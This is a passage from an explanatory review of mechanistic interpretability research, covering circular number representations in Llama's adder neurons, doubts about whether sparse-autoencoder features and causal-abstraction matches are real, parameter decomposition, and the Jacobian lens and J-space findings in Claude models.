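Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving information between prompts. For each task, they searched for a small subspace of the residual stream that carried the result. They then copied that part of the activation from the August question into an ordinary sum. The model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, whereas it might have answered 2 if it had already worked out the month. Across all transfers from months questions to sums, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than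 60 percent of the time, and it never answered with a month. In the other direction, information from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to an unrelated months question. These transfers worked about as often as the model normally answers months questions correctly.

The same test can locate an error. When asked which month is twenty months after October, the model gives the wrong answer, although the sum it needs is just 20 + 10. In 63 percent of transfers from questions the model had got wrong, the correct sum was still present, so the mistake in those cases must come from converting the number to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model does this conversion.

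These results are good evidence that the mechanism is a two-step program, "add, then convert to a month". But an ordinary program can usually call the same function from different places, and the model can't use the second step wherever it would be useful. Converting 14 to February amounts to taking 14 modulo 12, yet Llama failed when the researchers explicitly asked it to do arithmetic modulo 12.

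### An adder made of 28 neurons

Much of the addition happens in the layer 18 MLP. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 important neurons, about 0.2 percent of that layer. Disabling them lowered accuracy from 95 to 24 percent on sums of numbers up to 100. Disabling all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86 percent, mostly because of mistakes with large numbers. The model uses the same few neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

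The neurons form separate groups for circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the research, explains that each group solves a smaller problem. For 6 + 8, the answer's position is 0 on the circle of 2, 4 on the circle of 5, and 4 on the circle of 10. Many numbers share these positions, including 4, 14 and 24, so the model also needs the longer circles. But 14 and 15 are easy to confuse on the circle of 100, where they are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the circle of 2, they are on opposite sides. When the researchers disabled only the two neurons for odd and even numbers, the model gave more probability to the numbers just above and below the correct answer.

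Feucht and colleagues also changed the positions on the circles directly, using probes trained only on ordinary sums. They had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their normal size before the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours changed as predicted. They take this as a sign that changing the circles alone may not fully override later computation, and Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete. It is also unclear whether other models have the same adder.

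*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with small weight updates made the circles in layer 18 sharper, so the extra training seems to have improved an existing representation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B adds three numbers, attention heads in layers 15 and 16 transfer information that later layers use. Two heads in later layers gave a strong signal under the logit lens, but the model could get the answer without them.

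### Do the accounts conflict?

The neuron rules and the circles can describe the same mechanism. When the question is about hours, one of the 28 Llama neurons multiplies two signals. The first is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. On its own, this neuron looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but its output is also an arrow in the plane of the circle of 5. The arrows from the whole group add up to one that points to the correct sum.

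Haiku's two paths could also fit this description. The last digit is a position on a circle of 10, and the rough size could come from a straight line or a long circle. The evidence comes from different models, so this connection is only a possibility.

The accounts disagree about whether the rules are organised enough to count as an algorithm. An algorithm should treat all sums in the same way, whereas a bag of heuristics could handle some sums well and others badly, depending on which rules the model learned. Llama's adder looks more like an algorithm, because each group of neurons covers a whole circle and different groups write along orthogonal directions. But Feucht and colleagues analysed only 28 neurons in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues also studied neurons in much later layers that promote answers. The model could compute the sum in an orderly way and then use a collection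 of rules to turn it into a token.

Llama's behaviour nearly matches a program for ordinary addition, since it got 95 percent of the sums right. A program that matched the model fully would have to make the same mistakes, and none of the three accounts provides one. The best candidate for the mechanism is a program that adds on several circles at once and then selects the number that fits them all. The evidence is much stronger for the adding step than for the selecting step.

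### How the model explains its answer

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a correct program for the sum, but it doesn't match the two paths in the attribution graph. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of producing a sum in a single step.

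The mismatch applies to answers the model gives immediately. If the model writes out the columns and carries first, later steps can use those digits, so the written method can become part of the computation. The model still has to add the digits in each column, and it may do that with circular representations of the digits or a memorised table.

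## Are features and circuits found in the network or imposed by the method?

Different methods often divide the same network into different parts. For example, a neuron in Llama's adder looks like a separate rule if we study it alone, but like part of a circle if we study it with its neighbours. Sometimes such differences are harmless, as when one map of a city shows its roads and another shows its bus routes. But if a method would find plausible features or circuits in almost anything, we learn little about the network from its results.

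### Is "car or cat" a feature?

Olah's example of an arbitrary mixture was a detector for cars and cats, and Elhage and colleagues also treat "car" and "cat" as two features. But none of the definitions of "feature" that Olah considered leads to exactly this conclusion.

If a feature is any function of the input, a search for features can't fail, because "car or cat" and "car, in a photo with an odd number of bright pixels" both count as features.

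If a feature is a property that people can name, "car or cat" still qualifies, since we just named it. We could require a single word, but then the answer depends on the language. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, so "blue" would be one feature in English and a mixture of two in Russian. The definition also excludes properties that nobody understands yet. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a chemical structure that a protein-folding model learns before chemists discover it. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers could locate such a property, measure it and change it without being able to say what it means. They prove that an idealised model has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, but most of those properties are arbitrary functions. As they say, whether trained models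 use any that we couldn't describe is an empirical question.

Defining features as independent units works better. Suppose cars and cats appear in photos independently of each other. We could record each as 1 if present and 0 if absent, or record the sum and difference of those two numbers, which give the same information. But the sum and difference aren't independent. If the sum is 1, the difference must be 1 or −1, and if the sum is 0 or 2, the difference must be 0. So by this definition, the features are "car" and "cat". However, real properties are correlated. Cars usually appear with roads, and "street scene" might be more independent of everything else than either "car" or "road".

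Elhage and colleagues think of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit this definition is slightly circular. It makes the question empirical, because we can check whether networks have neurons for cars, but the answer depends on what "sufficiently large" means. A larger network might have neurons for taxis, vans and sports cars but none for cars in general, in which case "car" would itself be a mixture.

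Part of the confusion comes from using one word for both the content of a representation, such as cars, and its vehicle, the neuron or direction that carries it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. The first two definitions are about contents, while the last two are mostly about how a network divides up its vehicles.

Another option is to look at what the network does with a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information, and if inserting the information into another run can make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. On this view, "car or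 cat" could be a feature of one network and not of another. A network trained only to separate photos of cars and cats from all other photos might use "car or cat" but not "car" alone.

### Autoencoders of different sizes

A sparse autoencoder is a rough stand-in for the larger network in the fourth definition, since it gives each of its features a separate unit. If that definition identifies real features, autoencoders of different sizes should find the same features once they are large enough.

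Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features, and used two more trained on Gemma 2 2B. They asked whether any autoencoder's list of features was complete and whether its features were atomic, meaning they can't be broken down further.

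One test of completeness is to insert features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information the smaller one missed, and if it gets worse, the feature duplicates information already there. In GPT-2, features usually improved the reconstruction if their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One was a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3.

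To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first. This "meta-SAE" had to rebuild each of 49,152 directions from about four directions in a list of 2,304. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder about the same size as the meta-SAE.

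The first result is strong evidence that small autoencoders miss things. The second is less conclusive, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so a good deal of the Einstein feature isn't in its parts. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, and a model has to distinguish him from Einstein somehow. The experiments show that whether Einstein counts as one feature or several depends on how many features we allow. Leask and colleagues don't claim to know whether a complete and atomic list of features exists. They advise researchers to try several autoencoder sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

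### Autoencoders with different starting weights

Researchers choose an autoencoder's size deliberately, but the random seed, which sets its starting weights, shouldn't matter at all if the features are in the network. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that training was robust to the change.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions both matched those of the same partner, with a cosine similarity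 of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the features were shared, and 30 percent were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

Differences between the autoencoders help explain the disagreement. Earlier studies used smaller autoencoders with the ReLU function and the penalty on total strength, and found that more than 90 percent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with this penalty than with the newer TopK method. Agreement fell as they added features and rose as they trained for longer.

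Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted fairly well where it would be active. The feature matched to it in the other autoencoder had a similarity to it of 0.10. Even when nine autoencoders were compared, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. So an interpretable feature can be missing when the autoencoder is trained again.

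Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replied that the unstable features matter less than their number suggests. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features turned up in nearly every run, a smaller group turned up in almost none, and the average was about 75 percent. (This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, perhaps because these autoencoders were half the size and only the writing directions had to match.)

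The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

They also found that the unstable features in different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. Two autoencoders might divide up the same region differently and both describe it correctly, just as two surveyors can choose different axes for the same field. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about as well on other runs, which supports this explanation. However, the region takes up around 60 percent of the dimensions, and two regions of that size would overlap a lot by chance.

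This fits what we know about feature manifolds. If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, an autoencoder can cover that circle with overlapping pieces in many equally good ways. The circle would then be in the network, but the autoencoder and its random seed would determine where each piece starts and ends.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a feature comes from the network's training either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes with random weights. In many settings, these autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as autoencoders for trained models did. When a language model described the features and tested the descriptions, the scores were also similar.

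The structure probably comes from the text. Even a transformer with random weights gives the word "lion" a different vector from other words, and later layers preserve much of the difference. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that is accurately described as "lion", even though the network has learned nothing about lions.

Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine control and measuring how abstract the features are. Their result undermines average interpretability scores as evidence that an autoencoder has recovered what a model computes, but it doesn't undermine evidence from interventions. When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude began to talk about the bridge, and a random network has no such behaviour to change.

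### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction is meant to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, which we don't learn from interventions on single features. We match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network and run both on one input. Then we give a variable and its matching part the values they would have on a second input. If the algorithm describes the network, the two should then produce the same output. The score is the share of these swaps for which the outputs match.

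We can try this on the tiny network that adds i, j and k, whose hidden neurons hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and whose output copies the second. The algorithm is "compute S = i + j, then add k". S is 7 on the inputs 3, 4 and 5, and 2 on the inputs 1, 1 and 9. If we run the algorithm on the first set of inputs but replace S with 2, it gives 2 + 5 = 7. The first neuron is the obvious counterpart of S, but the output doesn't depend on it, so setting it to 2 leaves the output at 12 and the algorithm fails the test.

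But the definition doesn't require S to correspond to a single neuron. Suppose we match S to the second neuron minus the third. On the first input, this is 12 − 5 = 7, as it should be. To change it to 2 while leaving k alone, we set the second neuron to 7, and the output becomes 7. With this match, the algorithm passes on every pair of inputs. So the earlier conclusion that the network doesn't add i and j first relied on the assumption that each variable has its own neuron.

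The second match looks like cheating, because any number can be written as k plus some other number. But researchers have good reasons to look beyond single neurons, since trained networks spread variables over many of them. A common method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find the subspace with the highest score, so the result depends on which matches the search allows.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

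Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how many explanations can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 such circuits. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose value is consistent with the neuron's activation. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

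They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested two ways to compute XOR from simpler gates:

- Check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they aren't both 1 (NAND), then combine the results with AND.
- Check for "a but not b" and for "b but not a", then combine the results with OR.

Both algorithms were present, with perfect scores on the swapping test. Together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

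When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

An explanation of a language model has to account for much more behaviour than an explanation of XOR, which has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so fewer explanations might fit. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a network on several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell, although the decline levelled off after four gates. But when they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that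 the problem could disappear in large language models, but say that somebody would have to show why.

Their circuits also only had to work after the rest of the network had been removed, which is a fairly weak test. The dispute over circuits in weight-sparse transformers shows that a part can work alone without being what the whole network uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, that an explanation must account for everything in the network and justify what it leaves out.

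### When any match is allowed

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if we can use any function at all to match an algorithm to a network, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it.

A network that computes XOR with a single hidden number shows how the proof works. For inputs a and b, the hidden number is h = 2a + b, and the output is 1 if h is between 0.5 and 2.5 and 0 otherwise. The table matches values of h to the variables in Méloux and colleagues' two algorithms.

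| h | Inputs a, b | Output | First algorithm: NAND, OR | Second algorithm: only a, only b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1.5 | none | 1 | unused | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0, 0 | unused |

We first list the inputs. Each has a different value of h, so for each one we can write down the values that the algorithm's variables would have. This works for any algorithm, whatever the network does.

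The second step deals with swaps, which can create combinations that no input produces. In the first algorithm, if we take the inputs 0, 0 and replace NAND with its value for 1, 1, we get NAND = 0 and OR = 0. The algorithm would then output 0, so we assign this combination to h = 4, a value that no input uses and for which the network also outputs 0. In the second algorithm, the impossible combination is "only a" and "only b" both being true, which should give 1, so we assign it to h = 1.5. Now every swap gives the right output, and both algorithms get a perfect score.

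An activation space of real numbers has endless unused values, so the same trick works for much larger algorithms. The main requirements are that different inputs have different activations and that every possible output has enough activations that lead to it. The tiny adder fails the first requirement because it has the same hidden values for 3, 4, 5 as for 4, 3, 5. No match can recover j + k, which is 9 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the algorithm "add j and k, then add i" fails. In language models, different prompts rarely have exactly the same activations, so this requirement rarely rules out an algorithm.

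Sutter and colleagues also tested the idea in practice by training flexible nonlinear matches on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. A random model can't do this, but the algorithm still got a perfect score on the swapping test, so that score must have come from the trained match.

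### Why linear matches need an assumption

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear matches, in which each variable has its own direction or subspace. Then neither algorithm fits the network that has only one hidden number, because two variables that we can set separately need at least two dimensions. Most researchers who use causal abstraction allow only linear matches.

But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't justify the restriction. We need a separate reason to believe the linear representation hypothesis, that the network stores its variables linearly. A failed test can therefore mean either that the network doesn't follow the algorithm or that it does but stores a variable nonlinearly. For example, the recurrent networks with onion representations store two tokens and output them in order, but we would wrongly reject this description if we tested for the second token along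 a direction of its own.

A successful linear test isn't conclusive either. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can separate any 4,097 activations into any two groups, as long as the activations aren't arranged in some special way. Hänni and colleagues proved that even a wide layer with random weights contains a direction for the AND of every pair of features. Researchers should therefore test a match on inputs they didn't use to choose it. A table like the one above has no entries for new inputs, so a match that also works on them is more likely to reflect the network.

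Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because once we allow nonlinear matches, we have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better score. The evidence for feature manifolds makes this a practical problem too. A circle of weekdays fits in a linear subspace, but we need a nonlinear function to read the day from it. If we allow sines and cosines for this reason, we need a reason not to allow more complex functions as well.

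### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) provides good evidence that internal structure is not entirely a matter of interpretation, although the results so far might suggest that it is. The paper compares small networks that draw a picture by taking the coordinates of a point and giving its colour. If we run such a network for every point, each hidden neuron also produces a picture, so we can see everything the neuron does without an autoencoder or matching.

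Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull, and the two outputs look almost identical. In the evolved network, the pictures that individual neurons produce are orderly and build up the skull's symmetry in stages. Changing a single weight can open and close the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, the neurons produce irregular, patchy pictures, and changing a weight tends to distort the whole image.

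Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network builds what should be one thing, such as the symmetry between left and right, from unrelated pieces. It is entangled because things that should be separate, such as the mouth and the eyes, depend on the same weights. The difference between the networks is real in the sense that it predicts what happens when we change them.

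It is much less clear that large models are fractured in the same way, as Kumar and colleagues suspect. A network can reproduce one picture without learning that mouths can open. The evolved network developed through a series of earlier pictures that visitors selected, so the result may be due more to this history than to gradient descent. Language models have to handle enormous variety, which makes reusing parts more useful.

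The evidence from language models is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours, which is the opposite of fracture. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, twelve prompts that all led to the word "during" had no active feature in common. This could be a sign of fracture, or it could come from the transcoder, which tends to split features too finely.

### Is there one right decomposition?

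Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations already exist in the network and can be discovered. They reason that a network can generalise to new inputs only if it has picked up some regularity in its training data, and that this regularity must exist somewhere in its internal structure. In their view, the steps by which the network gets from input to output are already an implicit explanation of its behaviour. For a researcher's explanation to be faithful, it must predict the network's outputs, and its intermediate steps must also closely match the network's activations layer by layer.

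This gives researchers a target, but it doesn't specify what counts as a close match. The steps of an explanation are statements like "the input contains a car", while activations are lists of numbers, so we have to translate between them before we can compare them. Sutter and colleagues showed that if any translation is allowed, almost every explanation is faithful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that no explanation is free of theory. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and linear, and a TopK autoencoder adds the assumption that weakly active features don't matter much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose. Someone who wants guarantees about a model's behaviour needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly in one direction.

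Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to decompose a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these levels is the correct one. A part at one level, such as a neuron that fires, is a whole mechanism at the next level down. They conclude that we should judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand, predict and change the network's behaviour, and that different purposes may need different decompositions.

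A sensible answer to some of the puzzles is that how we divide a network into features depends on what we want to know. "Einstein" can be one feature for someone who wants to know whom a text mentions, and several for someone studying how the model groups scientists. The two descriptions are compatible, just as a description of a heart is compatible with a description of its cells.

The two XOR algorithms are harder to reconcile, because they are at the same level and serve the same purpose but disagree about what the network computes first. Méloux and colleagues chose such cases deliberately. They mention that physicists accept a similar situation, in which two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

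But in the network with one hidden number, the first algorithm is a better explanation than the second, even though their scores are equal. The output depends on whether h is above 0.5, which is equivalent to OR, and whether it is below 2.5, which is equivalent to NAND. The first algorithm's variables therefore correspond to boundaries that the network uses. The second algorithm has to distinguish h = 1 from h = 2, which the rest of the network treats alike, so that distinction doesn't come from how the network computes its output.

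We can apply this check here because the network's formula fits on one line. In a language model, researchers would have to intervene on activations to find out which differences between them affect later layers. They would also have to decide how small an effect to ignore, which again depends on what the explanation is for.

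## What can be studied instead of features in activations?

Activations are only the results of a network's computation, and there seem to be many equally good ways to divide them into features. Some researchers have therefore started to divide up the weights, which carry out the computation. Others continue to work with activations, but sort them by what the model can do with them or translate them into prose. Critics of the whole approach prefer to start from the behaviour of the complete model.

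### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of other vectors, called components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three aims. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible.

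The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) estimated which components mattered most for an input, added those few together, and trained them to give the same output as the whole network. Each component took as much memory as the network itself, so later versions split each weight matrix W into smaller pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of the input with v and adds that multiple of u to the output. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (0, 3) is the sum of two pieces. One reads the input's first coordinate and writes along (2, 0), and the other reads the second coordinate and writes along (3, 3). The second piece contributes nothing on the input (5, 0), so we could delete it for that input. A matrix can have more pieces than dimensions, which allows for superposition.

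The pieces resemble transcoder features, but they are parts of the original network, not of a replacement for it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) builds on this similarity, defining each piece by what it reads from one activation and writes to the next.

In a deep network, it is harder to tell which pieces an input needs, because later layers may ignore or cancel what a piece writes. Researchers therefore train a second network to predict an importance g, between 0 and 1, for every piece at every token. They then multiply each piece by

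m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength at all. Training pushes the importances towards 0 but also tries to keep the output the same whatever the values of r.

This is stricter than checking that we can remove all the unneeded pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both count as important.

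The stricter rule also excludes a useless solution, a lookup table with one component for each training example. Each component gives the right output for its own example, and one extra component makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would look perfect if we ran each example with all the other components removed, but it fails when those components can stay partly switched on.

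### How far this reaches into language models

In toy models, where the right answer is known, these methods have recovered mechanisms that span several neurons or layers, work on features in superposition, or have more than one dimension. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) lists these results, along with earlier work that found induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task. The paper then decomposes a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

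The method could use up to 38,912 pieces across 24 weight matrices, and it used about 10,000. Processing a token required 205 of them on average. Many pieces were active on a recognisable type of input. In the attention layers, the pieces usually spanned several heads, so they can be used to study computations that no single head carries out. Attribution graphs have had trouble with such computations.

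The reconstruction is less impressive. The original model had a loss of 2.71. When Bushnaq and colleagues weakened the supposedly unneeded pieces by random amounts, the loss rose to 2.84, and when they kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, it rose to 2.94. These increases matter because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after only 27 percent of its training, and 2.94 after 12 percent. With each method's usual training, the decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared the methods on matching objectives.

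They also searched for the most damaging way to weaken the unneeded pieces, measuring damage by the KL divergence from the original model's predictions (0 means the predictions are identical). The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160 steps. So some combinations of "unneeded" pieces matter a great deal.

Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition but don't think complete robustness is the right goal. Pieces that the model doesn't use on an input still cause a little interference, and a thorough search can find ways to add up this interference until it changes the output. They don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest that it depends on which changes researchers want to make to a model. Not knowing this is a serious gap, because robustness is the main evidence that the pieces are real mechanisms.

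They did edit the model by changing what one piece, active in emoticons, writes, so that the model would be more likely to output the letter "o" there. A small update learned by fine-tuning did better, and they say they cherry-picked the example. Still, we can see which weights to change from a list of pieces, but not from a list of features in activations.

### Words the model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens does study activations, but it picks out only the directions that tend to make the model output a particular word, immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed it as a refinement of the logit lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The logit lens skips the layers between an activation and the output, whereas the Jacobian lens replaces them with their average linear effect.

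Write h(ℓ, t) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate of one vector on each coordinate of another. The lens uses the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

taken over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, we compute

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

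where W_U is the matrix that produces the token scores and norm is the usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words.

Averaging over prompts removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose a small push along a direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one prompt and by 1 in another. The average is 2, so the lens links this direction to "spider". If the push instead raises the score by 3 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in the other, the average is 0 and the lens does not link the direction to "spider".

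Each word in the vocabulary gets its own vector at each layer. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so they may span the whole residual stream, but usually only about 25 are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these vectors in positive amounts. Despite its name, it isn't a subspace. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

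### Swapping and suppressing the words

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the activation that lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the answer became 6.

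On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5. Swapping "France" for "China" also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as we would expect if several later computations use the same vector. But across 16 such types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present.

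One objection is that the lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so it is unsurprising that changing them changes the output. Gurnee and colleagues give one partial answer. Swapping the intermediate word ("spider") took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8"), so the "spider" vector probably doesn't just encode the answer.

The researchers also computed a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split each vector into a part in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part had only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent when they held the J-space part fixed. The remainder therefore seems to affect the answer mostly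 through the J-space part.

To suppress the J-space, they removed the ten strongest vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When suppression was heaviest, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification was almost unchanged. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

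### One fact in two formats

A model can hold the same fact both inside and outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

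They found something similar with line lengths. When the model was continuing text of a fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. In their earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count lay along a curve in six dimensions. So a model may use a precise geometric code for a routine task and a code based on words when it has to report the number or do something new with it.

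This makes it harder to say whether a model "represents" a property. A probe might detect Spanish in either format, but steering one format might not affect a task that uses the other.

The lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. It produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and researchers can't interpret some of its readings from later layers. It also returns an unordered list, so if "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present, the list doesn't show how they are related. This is the binding problem again. Nobody can yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space, so the others are called "automatic" partly on the basis of the experiment's results.

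### Commentary and replication

The word "workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised systems share a small selection of information. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, accept much of the parallel with the J-space in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but point to differences in organisation. They expect the brain's workspace to rely on dedicated neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else.

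They also questioned its capacity, since 25 active words is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. Later tests suggest that many of the words are aspects of the same idea. After reading a list of unrelated words, the model had only about six of them in the J-space across all layers, and one or two at any single layer.

They also asked whether information enters the J-space all at once, as the theory predicts. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38 percent of the way through the network, it settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary while exchanging ideas with the Anthropic team, and some of these experiments came out of that exchange. The commentary is therefore an expert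 review of the results, not an independent replication.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a small outside test of the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. It uses a similar prompt about the animal that spins webs. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws", while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the Jacobian lens can read earlier layers, at least on one prompt. But a readout alone can't confirm the more important claim that the model's reasoning depends on these vectors. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announces code and a demonstration on open models, which should make it easier for others to repeat the swaps.

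### Describing an activation in prose

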